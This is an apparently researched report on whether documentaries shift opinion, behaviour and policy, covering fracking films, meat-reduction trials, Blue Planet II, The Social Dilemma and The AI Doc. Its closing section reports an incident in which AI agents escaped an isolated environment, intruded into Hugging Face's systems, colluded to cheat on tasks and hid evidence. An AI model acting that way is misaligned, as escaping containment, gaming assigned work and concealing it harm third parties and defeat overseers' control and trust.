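Energy companies had also paid for their own film, *Truthland*, a rebuttal of *Gasland*. Type Investigations (2013) reported from tax records that a gas industry trade group gave Chesapeake Energy, a large fracking company, $1 million for the film. The film's website was briefly registered to one of Chesapeake's offices before its owners hid the registration. Several oil companies then helped distribute the film.

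McAleer and his co-directors promised to take no industry money for *FrackNation* (2013) and instead raised $212,265 from 3,305 people on Kickstarter, according to DeSmog's *Exposed* (2013). In the film, McAleer pursues Fox with questions that Fox declines to answer. Fox said that McAleer had harassed him and had a history of spreading misinformation, according to WHYY's *New documentary targets critics of fracking*. Industry groups promoted the film although they had not paid for it, which Common Dreams (2013), a left-wing news site, treats as evidence of a tie to the industry. The film's small donors make it more credible than *Truthland*, but they don't guarantee that its claims are accurate.

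Vasi's team left the effect of these films on local campaigns to future research. The closest evidence comes from an Australian experiment on coal seam gas. For *Feelings About Fracking*, Hine, Clarke and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 549 residents of a large city to watch a short video that was for the industry, against it or neutral. The videos for and against the industry each shifted opinion modestly in the intended direction. Two weeks later, among the 317 people who answered again, only the effect of the video against the industry had lasted.

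Emotion may explain why. Hine and colleagues found that the videos changed how people felt about the gas as well as how risky they thought it was. In *Green Narratives* (2016), people who became more absorbed in news, documentary or entertainment about fracking and genetically modified organisms felt more negative emotion, saw greater risks and wanted stricter regulation. The researchers could not assign people to be absorbed, so the more absorbed people may have been more worried to begin with. Still, an industry film that explains the chemistry of methane may not offset the emotional effect of seeing a tap on fire.

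### How long the bans lasted

States can overturn local fracking bans. In Denton, Texas, a councilman planned a screening of *Gasland* in 2011, and voters banned fracking in the city in November 2014. Six months later, Texas made such bans illegal. Ohio's Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a city could not use its own ordinances to block drilling that the state had permitted, and in 2016 Colorado's Supreme Court struck down Longmont's ban. In 2014, however, New York's highest court upheld two towns' right to keep drillers out. Vasi's team counted bans when councils adopted them and left out three that towns later repealed, so their results cannot show how many bans stayed in force. Their finding about how bans passed still holds, although the reversals mean the bans achieved less.

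New York went furthest. The state had put large-scale fracking on hold in 2008, two years before *Gasland*, for an environmental review that officials expected to finish within a year. Opponents pressed for further rounds of review, and in December 2014 Governor Andrew Cuomo announced a permanent ban. According to Roll Call's *New York Moves to Ban Fracking* (2014), his administration's study concluded that the data were limited and the risks not fully known. The film cannot have caused the original pause, but it may have helped prolong it by bringing people to the meetings and hearings, although no one has measured how much.

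The state later wrote the ban into law, and in December 2024 Governor Kathy Hochul extended it to fracking with carbon dioxide. A Texas company had proposed using that method, and the existing law covered only water and propane, according to WAMC's *Hochul signs bill expanding New York's fracking ban* (2024). In 2026, President Donald Trump pressed Hochul to allow fracking, and she said in March that she had refused, according to French's *Hochul says she rebuffed Trump on fracking* (2026). Bruce Blakeman, that year's Republican candidate for governor, promised to allow it to make energy more affordable, Newsday reported.

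A landowning family has also asked a federal court to stop the state enforcing the ban. In their complaint, *Woodward v. Lefton*, they argue that fracking is the only commercially viable way to extract gas from the Marcellus Shale and that New York has long treated mineral rights as a separate form of property. In June, Food & Water Watch and two other groups that had organised for the ban asked to join the case to defend it (*Enviro Groups Back Defense of New York’s Landmark Fracking Ban*, 2026).

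## Experiments and follow-up studies with whole films

The research on *Gasland* could not fully separate the film's influence from that of the activists who chose where to show it. Experimenters avoid this problem by deciding at random who watches. The most careful experiments with whole documentaries concern meat and plastic, not technological risk, but they test an assumption campaigners often make, that people who want to act after watching a film will do so.

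### A film about meat, tested three times

*Effectiveness of a Theory-Informed Documentary to Reduce Consumption of Meat* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) reports three randomised trials of *Good For Us*, a 20-minute documentary from the animal welfare charity The Humane League. The film argues for a plant-based diet on grounds of health, the environment and animal suffering. Drawing on psychological research, its makers used slaughterhouse footage to provoke disgust, cut from chickens in a factory farm to packaged chicken in a supermarket, and had a narrator describe the growing demand for vegan food, because people tend to follow what others do.

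For the first trial the researchers recruited 649 American adults online and assigned each to watch either the film or a TED talk of the same length about shame. Twelve days later 574 of them reported what they had eaten in the past week. Those who watched the film had eaten a third of an ounce (9 grams) less meat, fish, eggs and dairy than those who watched the talk. The margin of error ran from about six ounces less to five and a half ounces more, so the trial rules out a large effect but not a reduction of, say, a hamburger a week.

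Because self-reported diets are open to social desirability bias, the team took unusual care to hide the study's purpose. The recruitment notice did not mention meat. The researchers invited people to the follow-up as if it were a separate study, a method they call naïve re-recruitment, and added decoy questions about sugary drinks and refined grains. They did not ask about diet before the film, because that would have revealed the purpose. Only 3% of the film's viewers showed signs of having guessed it, compared with 1% of the control group.

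In the second trial, the team showed the same videos to 300 new people and asked them immediately, rather than after a delay, how their consumption was likely to change over the next seven days. Of those who saw the film, 68% said they would eat less meat and animal products, compared with 20% of the control group. None of the 100 studies in the team's earlier review had found an effect that large.

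The same 300 people also reported what they had eaten in the week before the experiment, which the film could not have changed. People who saw the film reported eating about four ounces less than the control group. The difference may be due to chance, but Mathur and colleagues note that it is close to the typical effect in earlier studies, most of which were open to the same bias.

The third trial tested the film under the most favourable conditions. The team invited the 8,346 people on a Stanford University register of volunteers for nutrition research, and 665 took part. The team showed the film in three parts with questions after each, then asked viewers to pledge to cut down on particular foods, telling them that many earlier participants had done so. Those who pledged chose a date and a strategy, and received an email a week later reminding them of both. Sixty per cent of viewers pledged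 to reduce or give up at least one food. Two weeks after the film, viewers reported eating about two and a half ounces a week less than the control group, a difference that was again well within the margin of error. Only 217 people answered the follow-up, so this trial is weaker evidence than the first.

The table gives the results in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean less meat and animal products.

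| What people reported | When the researchers asked | People assigned | Effect | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to eat less in the next week | Straight after the film | 300 | 0.65 | 0.41 to 0.88 |
| Eating in the week before the film | Straight after the film | 300 | 0.12 | −0.11 to 0.35 |
| Eating in the past week | 12 days later | 649 | 0.01 | −0.15 to 0.17 |
| Eating in the past week, with pledges and a reminder | 14 days later | 665 | 0.09 | −0.14 to 0.32 |

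Seeing the film appeared to be linked to what people had eaten beforehand at least as strongly as to what they ate afterwards, so the film may not have caused the difference in later eating.

Some of the people who said they would eat less may have been telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. Others may have meant it but found the habit too hard to break or lost interest. The trials cannot fully separate these explanations because the researchers did not ask about intentions again 12 days later. By then, though, the two groups rated the importance of health, the environment and animal welfare about the same. If viewers had stayed convinced and only failed to change their diets, they should still have rated these higher than the other group did.

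A supplementary analysis of the first trial is more favourable to the film. Only 76% of viewers passed an attention check, and the researchers estimated that the film cut consumption among attentive viewers by nearly nine ounces a week. The simplest way to make this adjustment is to divide the overall effect by the extra share of people who passed because they had seen the film. That gives about half an ounce, so the larger figure depends heavily on the statistical model. In the third trial, where 92% passed, the estimate for attentive viewers was smaller and could have been due to chance.

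Few people outside an experiment would see as much of the film as these participants did. In 2019 The Humane League's advertising brought 13 million visits to websites showing this and similar documentaries, and visitors watched for a total of 8 million minutes, an average of under 40 seconds a visit.

### Forty-one trials together

A single film may have little effect just because it is a poor one. *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (Green, Smith and Mathur, 2025) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one average. It includes only randomised trials that measured what people ate at least a day after the intervention began, normally with at least 25 people in each group. The 41 trials that qualified had about 87,000 participants and tested 112 interventions, including leaflets, lectures, videos, text messages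 and menu changes.

The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.02 to 0.12. Based on how much diets varied in the first trial of *Good For Us*, that would be about two and a half ounces a week. Correcting for publication bias, the tendency of positive results to be published more easily than negative ones, reduced the average to 0.01. The ten trials that used video averaged 0.01 even without the correction. Those ten include Mathur's own trials, so the figure is not a fully independent check on them. In an online summary, *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, Green adds that 95 of the 112 results were not statistically significant, and that trials published by charities found a slight backlash on average.

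Earlier reviews reached much more optimistic conclusions, and the difference seems to come from which studies and outcomes they included. When Green and colleagues added 22 studies that had narrowly missed their criteria, the average effect rose to 0.20. Nine of the ten largest effects in one earlier review were on attitudes or intentions, and the tenth came from a study without random assignment.

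The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked two experts to assess the meta-analysis. Reinstein, Capitán and Jan (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that both praised its openness but were critical on the whole. Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, objects that the team left out small studies unnecessarily and guessed many of the effect sizes, for example by entering 0.01 when a paper reported only that it had found no effect. These are good reasons not to rely on the exact average, but they weaken the conclusion about film less, since the first trial of *Good For Us* found the same thing with a large sample and few dropouts.

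Some attempts have worked. Trials that asked people to cut only red and processed meat had an average effect of 0.25, perhaps because it is easier to replace beef with chicken than to give up both. One trial in the main analysis, by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante, replaced an introductory economics lecture with one on the health and environmental case against meat. The researchers tracked what the students ate in their college dining halls and found that they ate less meat for three years. The trial shows that a single persuasive session can change a habit, although a lecture from one's own professor has an authority that an online video lacks, and these students ate together in the same place every day.

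### *Blue Planet II* and the plastic cup

The BBC nature series *Blue Planet II* (2017), which showed plastic pollution in the oceans, has a reputation for changing how people shop. Rapid Transition Alliance's *the attenborough effect and the downfall of plastics* reports that 88% of people surveyed in Britain said they had changed their behaviour since watching it. This figure may overstate the change, because people were reporting their own behaviour and the socially approved answer was obvious.

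In *Evaluating the impact of the documentary series Blue Planet II*, Dunn, Mills and Veríssimo (2020) randomly assigned 150 volunteers to watch one of two films and observed what they did. One group saw *Blue Planet II*, and the other saw the original *The Blue Planet* from 2001, which is also about the sea but has no message about plastic or conservation. This comparison let the researchers separate the effect of the message from the general effect of watching beautiful footage of marine life.

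Before and after the screening, participants answered a questionnaire on marine conservation and chose a drink and a snack in either plastic or paper packaging. According to Dunning's *‘Blue Planet II’ may not have caused a change in plastic preference*, the researchers offered the same soft drinks in both kinds of cup so that taste could not explain the choice. Viewers of *Blue Planet II* understood marine conservation much better afterwards, but the groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose plastic.

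The conditions favored the film, since the choice cost nothing, the alternative was on the same table and the film was fresh in everyone's mind. If a film can't get people to pick up a paper cup in those conditions, it will probably not change their weekly shopping. But a sample of 150 could have missed a shift of ten percentage points, which would matter a good deal across a national audience. People in a study may also choose a snack without thinking of it as an environmental decision.

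The experiment also cannot detect effects that reach people through other people. Dunn suggests that the series may have got the public talking about plastic and made the subject easier for politicians to take up. *Did the Blue Planet set the Agenda for Plastic Pollution?* (Males and Van Aelst, 2020) treats that as a separate question about the agendas of the public, the media and politicians. Shops and governments could have acted on plastic even if the series had not changed which cups viewers chose.

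### *The Age of Stupid* after 15 months

Howell followed her Edinburgh viewers of *The Age of Stupid* for 15 months after the screenings. *Investigating the long-term impacts of climate change communications* (Howell, 2014) reports that 104 of the original 241 viewers answered the last survey, in June 2010.

The film had strengthened viewers' belief that they could do something about climate change, but this effect had faded by the first follow-up and did not return. Among those 104, 86.5% held that belief after 15 months, compared with 89.2% before the film. The share who were "very concerned" was 86.5% before the film, 89.3% straight afterwards and 78.8% after 15 months. Neither final figure differed significantly from its level before the film. The people who stayed in the study had been more committed than those who dropped out, so the fading was, if anything, probably worse among the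 dropouts.

Howell had no control group, so a general decline in concern could have hidden a lasting effect. Without a control group, researchers can also mistake a general change for a lasting effect. In *The “Eat Less Meat” one-month challenge*, researchers asked French students to pledge to eat less meat for a month. During that month, they cut back more than a randomly chosen group who were waiting their turn. Three months later, both groups were eating less meat than at the start, by the same amount.

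Howell's most telling result is about flying, which the film condemns at length. At the first follow-up, 20 of the people who later completed the last survey said that because of the film they would take their holidays that year without flying. By the end of the year, nine of them had flown. Howell calculates that about ten would have flown if their stated intention had made no difference. People who had planned not to fly for other reasons, either an older conviction or being unable to afford the fare, were considerably more likely to keep to their plan.

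The study also casts doubt on people's accounts of why they behave in certain ways. More respondents credited the film with their habits after 15 months than after ten weeks, although their total number of green habits had not changed. For many of the habits, at least half of those who credited the film at 15 months had earlier given a different reason. Howell thinks it unlikely that people who already dried their clothes on a rack began doing so more because of a film they had seen months before. They had probably changed their explanation to credit the film. This is a reason to be wary of any survey that asks viewers, long afterwards, what a documentary led them to do.

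The film may have had more effect on viewers with the fewest green habits. In Howell's first follow-up, it had prompted no further action among 18.2% of them, compared with 89.5% of those with the most green habits. The first group had only 11 people, and they had more left to change. But the result fits *Using the transtheoretical model of behavioural change* (Howell, 2014), which divides behaviour change into stages and argues that films that mainly raise awareness suit people who have not yet given the matter much thought. Such people rarely go to see these films. Of Howell's viewers, 60.9% had come mainly out of concern about climate change. By contrast, Lowe, Brown and colleagues surveyed British filmgoers at *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), a Hollywood disaster film about abrupt climate change, and found that only 5% had come out of interest in climate or environmental films. The filmgoers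 in this survey also left more concerned, at least in the short term.

### Why knowledge moves more than behaviour

In these studies, knowledge rose easily, intentions rose sharply for a while and behaviour hardly changed. A review of research on climate content by Albert (2023), the British screen industry's sustainability organisation, similarly found that concern is relatively easy to raise but that changes in behaviour are usually short-lived. It also found that a clear call to action and repeated exposure help.

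Part of the explanation is that some outcomes require more of viewers than others. A film supplies knowledge directly, and an attentive viewer can repeat it an hour later. Stating an intention goes a step further but still takes little effort. Changing one's diet means making a new decision several times a day, often in company, against habit and appetite. Circumstances also get in the way. Among Howell's viewers who wanted to do more about energy use at home, 51% named cost as an obstacle.

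Measurement probably exaggerates the pattern. Researchers can test knowledge with precise questions, but people have poor memories of what they ate. In studies that checked food questionnaires like Mathur's against detailed 24-hour records, the two agreed only moderately for meat and eggs. That much error could hide a small real change in diet. Participants' courtesy towards researchers also inflates the intentions they report, but it doesn't affect a covert measure of behaviour. The true gap between intentions and behaviour is therefore likely to be somewhat smaller than the one in the table.

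How well researchers guard against polite answers therefore affects what they find. Howell told cinemagoers little about her purpose, introduced her team as coming from the university without mentioning its environmental research centre, and stressed that nobody was expected to be doing everything on her list. These precautions were sensible, but people who fill in a climate questionnaire as they leave a climate film still know what it is about. Mathur's disguised follow-up is much stronger, though it relies on what people say they ate. Dunn and Jalil avoided misreporting by recording actual choices, but people may choose the paper cup because they know a researcher is watching.

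Behaviour can change even when attitudes do not appear to. In the museum-tour experiment *Museums as Policy Tools* (2026), visitors who took a tour designed to bear on migration gave more to charity than those who took a control tour, but their stated attitudes to migration did not detectably change. They enjoyed their tour less than the control group did, so gratitude to the organisers does not explain the donations. Giving to charity, like buying a carbon offset, is a single act and probably easier to prompt than a change in daily habits, which Nolan's students did not necessarily make after watching *An Inconvenient Truth*.

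### From diet to political opinion

The failure of *Good For Us* does not prove that a documentary cannot change politics. When a campaign wants people to support a law, their opinion is part of the outcome, and holding it takes no effort. Participants in tests of short messages about AI risk, for example, can say that AI companies need stricter rules without having to break a habit afterwards.

Green describes what economists call the consumer-citizen gap, in which people support bans on farming practices but keep buying the products. A film about factory farms might therefore change how viewers vote without changing what they eat. Green says that if he were a large donor, he might fund ballot measures and legal battles.

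The meat trials tested this on a small scale, and the results were disappointing. In the first, Mathur's team also measured interest in activism, which was 0.17 standard deviations higher among viewers of the film. But that was one of 17 secondary results, so one or two could easily reach that size by chance, and in the third trial interest was slightly lower among viewers. Evidence on opinion itself is more encouraging. *Foreign influencer operations* cites work by Mattingly and colleagues in 19 countries, which showed that watching China's state broadcaster shifts people's attitudes to China. Those attitudes may be easier to change because most people outside China have probably thought less about its government than about what they like to eat.

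The findings on persistence carry over better than those on diet, because Howell's viewers lost opinions and feelings as well as resolutions.

Lobbying and attending meetings, like dieting, take more effort than answering a poll and have to be repeated. Most of Howell's viewers wanted to do more to raise awareness or lobby politicians, but 70.7% of that group said they lacked the time. Twelve people, 7.5% of those who answered, said they had attended a rally outside the Scottish parliament because of the film. Such explanations proved unreliable, so the film may have prompted fewer than twelve people to attend.

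Even so, a film could change politics by persuading far fewer people than it would need to change the national diet. Every viewer of *Good For Us* who keeps eating meat reduces its effect on diet, whereas a handful of determined residents could organise a town against fracking. If the film had turned one viewer in 200 into a committed campaigner, the 327 people whom Mathur's team assigned to it in their first trial would have included only one or two, too few to noticeably change the group's average.

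## The Social Dilemma (2020) and The AI Doc (2026)

Viewers of *Gasland* who wanted to act could join local coalitions. For viewers of two later films about technology, that role is largely filled by the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit that campaigns to change how technology companies design their products. Its co-founder Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, appears in both *The Social Dilemma* (2020), about social media, and *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026), about artificial intelligence. Jeff Orlowski, who directed *The Social Dilemma*, began working with Harris in 2018. *The AI Doc* grew out of "The AI Dilemma", a talk Harris gave in 2023.

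*The Social Dilemma* had a huge audience, but there is little sign that anyone surveyed its viewers before and after watching or ran an experiment with it. *The AI Doc* had a small cinema audience and reached Netflix only in September 2026, so any influence on policy has had little time to appear.

### 38 million households

In *The Social Dilemma*, former employees of Google, Facebook and other companies explain that the platforms make money by holding people's attention and selling it to advertisers. They blame this business model for damage to mental health and politics. Between the interviews, actors play a family whose teenage son can't stop using his phone, and another actor plays the algorithms that keep drawing him back to it.

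Netflix released *The Social Dilemma* in September 2020. In its first 28 days, 38 million households watched it, making it the second most-watched documentary in the service's history, according to The Independent's *American Murder, Enola Holmes, and more*. What's on Netflix's *Every Old Viewing Statistic Netflix Released (Number of Accounts Watched)* notes that Netflix then counted any account that had played at least two minutes. Netflix now reports "views", the total hours watched divided by the running time. By that measure, the film would have had between about 0.8 million views, if every household had stopped at two minutes, and 38 million, if every household had watched all 94 minutes. Netflix counted its other documentaries the same way, so the film's rank is more informative than the number of households.

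The Center for Humane Technology's *Awareness in Action* puts the audience for The Social Dilemma at more than 100 million by 2025, but does not explain where the figure comes from. Exposure Labs, the production company, reports more than 5,000 screenings in over 130 countries. It gave hosts discussion guides and recordings of expert panels, and offered $500 prizes to students who filmed a debate about regulation. The film's *Impact Highlights* (2021) adds that the Center held 16 online events attended by more than 4,000 people in total, or about 250 at each. These numbers show an energetic campaign, but they are not evidence that anyone's views changed.

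### Did viewers leave social media?

As in *An Inconvenient Truth*, the practical advice in *The Social Dilemma* comes during the closing credits and is mostly about private habits, such as turning off notifications. In *Netflix’s The Social Dilemma highlights the problem with social media*, Barnet and Bossio (2020) say the film shows fairly accurately how platforms collect personal data to target advertising but is weak on solutions.

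Evidence of what viewers did after watching The Social Dilemma is mostly anecdotal. A writer for Digital Tattoo (2020), a University of British Columbia website about life online, judged from Twitter that people had become more aware of the problems but couldn't bring themselves to delete their accounts, though some of the writer's friends had deleted theirs. The writer also noted that Facebook lost nearly 2 million users in the United States and Canada that autumn, and thought the film might explain part of the decline.

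The film probably explains very little of the decline. Two million was about 1% of Facebook's daily users in the two countries. The company was comparing September with June, and the film came out on 9 September, so the figure includes any decline over the summer before its release. In July, Facebook had warned investors that numbers might dip as lockdowns eased and people went back out. Some viewers may still have quit, but even 200,000 departures would hardly show in a total of nearly 200 million.

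The film's effect on public discussion is also uncertain. *How Netflix's The Social Dilemma impacted the Big Tech conversation* (2020), by Pulsar, a company that sells social media analysis, found that online talk linking Facebook or Google to manipulation had peaked several times before the film's release. One peak came in January, partly because Shoshana Zuboff's book on surveillance capitalism had appeared on many end-of-year reading lists.

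### Facebook's rebuttal

Facebook took the film seriously enough to publish a rebuttal, *What ‘The Social Dilemma’ Gets Wrong* (2020), which makes seven points and accuses the film-makers of burying "the substance in sensationalism". A Bloomberg report carried by ThePrint (2020) dates the rebuttal to about 2 October, three weeks after the film's release.

Some of the complaints were fair. The film-makers had not included anyone then working at the companies, or any expert who disagreed with them. Facebook also observed that Netflix itself uses an algorithm to decide which subscribers should see *The Social Dilemma*. Elsewhere, the company did not address the question the film raised. It said it had removed 22 million pieces of hate speech in the second quarter of 2020 and had found over 94% of them before anyone reported them, but these figures don't show how much it missed.

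Its best evidence against the charge of addictive design was a 2018 change to the News Feed, the stream of posts that users see first. The change favoured posts from friends over viral videos and cut time on Facebook by 50 million hours a day. Facebook said it would not have done this if it only wanted people to use its services more. But a year after the rebuttal, the *Wall Street Journal* published internal documents in which Facebook's own researchers warned that the new system was rewarding outrage. The cut in hours may well have been real, but it was a poor example of the company putting users' wellbeing first.

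### How much of the law came from the film

The Center claims that the film has had a large influence on policy. It says that 42 state attorneys general who sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, in 2023 cited the film as a catalyst, and that the film helped to prompt a large group of lawsuits by families and school districts against Meta, Google, ByteDance and Snap. It also says that state and local officials routinely refer to the film when they restrict phones in schools or regulate how apps treat children. The Center has a stake in the film's reputation, and the page with these claims looks unfinished. Where Parents for Safe Online Spaces is named as a group that the film activated, the next words are "and TK", journalists' shorthand for text still to come.

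Politicians cited the film. Lindsey Graham, the Republican who then chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, brought it up when Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified in November 2020. But a senator who mentions a popular film may only want an example that voters will recognise. Congress was already interested in the subject, and Harris had testified to a Senate subcommittee in June 2019. Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, the model for California's own law, came into force a week before the film reached Netflix.

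Later events make the film's effect even harder to isolate. In September 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager. They included company research suggesting that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Haugen testified to the Senate in October, and in November a group of state attorneys general announced an investigation into Instagram. Two years later, states filed the lawsuit that the Center links to the film, accusing Meta of *knowingly* designing features that harm children. Haugen's documents bore directly on what the company knew, and a documentary made largely from former employees' opinions could not have replaced them.

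Age limits on accounts came later still. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s passed in 2024 and took effect in December 2025. By then politicians had also seen a warning from the US surgeon general, a bestselling book by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and several years of news about teenagers' mental health after the pandemic. *The Social Dilemma* may have made the public more receptive to all of this, or it may equally have been popular because parents were already worried. Researchers can't compare places where the film was and wasn't shown, as Jacobsen did for Gore's film, because Netflix offered it to subscribers almost everywhere at once.

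The film's effect on the Center is easier to see. According to the producers' report, it helped the Center reach new audiences and win funding, and the Center's podcast topped Apple's technology chart. *The Social Dilemma* enlarged an existing campaign group, whereas *DPT: Vaccine Roulette* had produced a new one. Harris therefore had a much bigger following by the time he gave the talk that led to *The AI Doc*.

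### What *The AI Doc* argues

Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, directed *The AI Doc* with Charlie Tyrell. It premiered at the Sundance Film Festival on 27 January 2026. Roher appears as an anxious father-to-be who wants to know whether AI will ruin his child's future. *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* (Silverstein, 2026), the festival's account of the premiere, reports that the team spoke to about 140 people and then interviewed more than 40 on camera. The interviewees include the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei) and Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis). Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg declined.

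Roher begins with people who fear existential risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. His wife asks him to find some hope, so he turns to optimists, who predict advances such as control of the climate. He next looks for a path between the two and finally questions the chief executives. He concludes that competition is the problem, because companies and countries are racing to build systems whose consequences none of them can foresee, and none wants to slow down alone.

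The film also covers harms that have already happened, including suicides linked to ChatGPT, sexual deepfakes and the environmental cost of data centres. The interviewees are less evenly balanced than the film's structure suggests. In *I Have This Baby on the Way. Are We Doomed?*, Ostrovsky (2026) points out that the pessimists include one of the field's founding researchers, an inventor of ChatGPT and Google DeepMind's chief scientist for artificial general intelligence. The founder of LinkedIn and a physicist who became famous on Twitter speak for the optimists. People who think AI is overhyped appear "mostly as a footnote".

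### From cinemas to Netflix

Focus Features opened *The AI Doc* in 786 American cinemas on 27 March. It took $646,020 in its first weekend, or $822 per cinema, and 61% less in its second. Its two-week total was $1,271,825, according to the film's box-office page on The Numbers. It came out for home viewing on 14 April, less than three weeks after it opened, so some people may have waited to watch it at home.

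The number of tickets depends on the average price. At $12 each,

$1,271,825 ÷ $12 ≈ 106,000 tickets.

At $10 a ticket, *The AI Doc* would have sold 127,000, and at $14 about 91,000. Even 127,000 is a small fraction of the roughly 3.7 million people who saw *An Inconvenient Truth* in American cinemas. Gore's film earned about 19 times as much but sold roughly 35 times as many tickets, because tickets were much cheaper in 2006. At $12 a ticket, the average cinema showing *The AI Doc* sold fewer than 70 over the opening weekend.

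Netflix added *The AI Doc* on 15 September. That week, the film missed the service's worldwide list of the ten most-watched English-language films, where *Shrek* was tenth with 2.2 million views (The Futon Critic, *Netflix Top 10*, 2026). It also missed the following week's list, where the tenth film had 2.5 million views, according to The Futon Critic. *The AI Doc* therefore had at most about 4.7 million views worldwide in its first two weeks on Netflix. That maximum is more than 40 times the estimated number of cinema tickets, so Netflix could have brought most of the film's audience without the film ever appearing on a list.

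| Film | What the figure counts | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| *An Inconvenient Truth* | US cinema tickets | about 3.7 million |
| *The Social Dilemma* | Households that watched at least two minutes in 28 days | 38 million |
| *The AI Doc* | US cinema tickets, at $12 each | about 106,000 |
| *The AI Doc* | Netflix views worldwide in the first two weeks | at most 4.7 million |

The table can't give an exact ranking because its rows count different things, but the gap between the two films' Netflix audiences is probably large. *The Social Dilemma* was close to being the service's most popular documentary, while *The AI Doc* had been on sale for five months when it arrived there.

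### The campaign around the film

Silverstein reports that the film ends by asking what people are going to do about AI. On the day of the Netflix release, the Center for Humane Technology asked readers of *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) to watch the film, share it with five people and host a screening. It hoped to create "massive public pressure that shifts culture, law, and incentives".

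The campaign's page, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc*, offers viewers a policy report called the AI Roadmap. Its seven principles include requiring companies to test AI products before release, making them liable for harm, opposing products designed to seem human, and setting international limits on AI. The Center lists the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, among its allies. One version of the page carries the slogan "From Movie to Movement", and another invites viewers to join the Human Movement, which it presents as a way for ordinary people to gain a say in decisions about AI.

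Sharing a film and joining a mailing list are quick, one-off acts, the kind that earlier films have prompted most easily. It is less clear what viewers should do next. Josh Fox could tell viewers of *Gasland* to ask their town council for a fracking ban, and the council could vote on it within months. The Center's principles range from data rights to treaties between governments, and no single official can grant them. Members of the Human Movement will need the Center or someone else to turn these principles into a specific bill that can be put to a vote.

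Harris's own account of how change would happen depends less on local organising. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), he compared AI development to an arms race and said the race will change once the competitors fear a loss for everyone more than they fear losing to one another. Advocates who cite *The Day After* have the same hope. For this to happen, the film must persuade a few executives and heads of government, who may be reachable without a mass audience. Roher did reach three of the executives, but only to interview them.

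Two of the film's makers have already changed what they do. Ted Tremper, a producer, became interim executive director of the Creators' Coalition on AI, which aims to unite the creative industries in their dealings with technology companies. Roher cancelled his ChatGPT subscription after OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon. These changes are small, but they fit Whiteman's argument that a film can mobilise its makers before it affects anyone else.

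### The charge of hype

The sharpest criticism comes from Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of the AI industry who was interviewed for the film. She agreed to take part because she thought Roher wanted to help audiences make sense of the debate. In *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* (Muldowney and Bender, 2026), she and the journalist Decca Muldowney call the result "a vehicle for hype of the doomer-booster variety". They mean that people who fear AI and people who celebrate it both assume the technology is, or soon will be, immensely powerful, so even a warning can serve as advertising for the companies.

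Muldowney and Bender also object to how the film handles facts. One speaker says, unchallenged, that AI can generate images "from scratch", although image generators depend on vast collections of pictures that people made. Another says that AI can find the patterns of the entire universe, just as language models find patterns in sentences. Muldowney and Bender complain that the film lumps different technologies together as AI, along with systems that do not exist. They add that Roher's journey is partly an effect of editing, since people he seems to consult late in the film have appeared earlier.

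The producers defend the film by saying that it offers a range of views and lets viewers "go on their own adventure", as Tremper told Ostrovsky. The chief executives mostly recite talking points, and Tremper says this is deliberate because it shows that even the people in charge have no plan. That explanation is a little convenient, since Roher admits that he couldn't get Altman to speak unguardedly. A scene in which Roher made a joke about *The Terminator* that Altman did not enjoy was cut.

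Presenting a range of views is reasonable for forecasts, on which experts disagree. It is a poor excuse for leaving factual claims unchecked, because most viewers cannot tell disputed claims from false ones. The defence is also hard to reconcile with the campaign, whose organisers already want viewers to support seven principles and whose co-founders are among the film's experts.

The broader charge of hype has weakened since Muldowney and Bender wrote in January. Their phrase "imaginary tech" covers the powerful systems that both camps expect, but by the autumn AI agents had carried out a serious intrusion that nobody had ordered. Bender also appears in the rival film that the article recommends, so she is not a neutral judge. Her complaint about unchallenged claims doesn't depend on how powerful AI becomes, and it is the criticism the filmmakers have answered least well.

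### Other AI films of 2026

The rival film is Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine* (2026), which also premiered at Sundance. Veatch began it after testing Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and finding that it produced racist and sexist images. She interviewed about three dozen experts and traced the statistical methods behind modern AI to the eugenics movement of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. She also covers the low-paid labour behind current systems and the environmental damage they cause. The film streams on PBS's documentary channel on YouTube and on Amazon Prime, and its website offers a book club and help with hosting screenings.

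Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine* and Roher's *The AI Doc* are likely to leave audiences with different ideas of the problem. Someone who accepts *Ghost in the Machine* may distrust talk of human extinction as a distraction, while someone who accepts *The AI Doc* may think the existing harms are minor by comparison. Both might still support the Center's first two principles, that companies should test their products and answer for the damage they cause.

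Netflix's *Instadocs: AI Gone Wild*, released on 12 October, covers a single event. In July, AI agents run by OpenAI researchers broke out of an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. Over two days, hundreds of them took some 17,000 actions inside the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They coordinated to cheat on their assigned tasks and tried to hide the evidence. Pozirekides (2026) says in *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents’ Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack*, an article on Netflix's own site, that some of the actions might have been felonies if people had committed them.

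The film-makers interviewed the head of Hugging Face and Ryan Greenblatt of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and investigated the intrusion. They also spoke to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress. They based the agents' behaviour on METR's report and used AI to create a voice for each agent. The showrunner, Steve Yaccino, says the team wanted to preserve the disagreements, colloquialisms and exclamation marks in the agents' messages. Viewers may still take a frightened or excited voice as evidence of what an agent felt, though a written log is not enough to establish that. *The Social Dilemma* took a similar liberty when it cast an actor as an algorithm.

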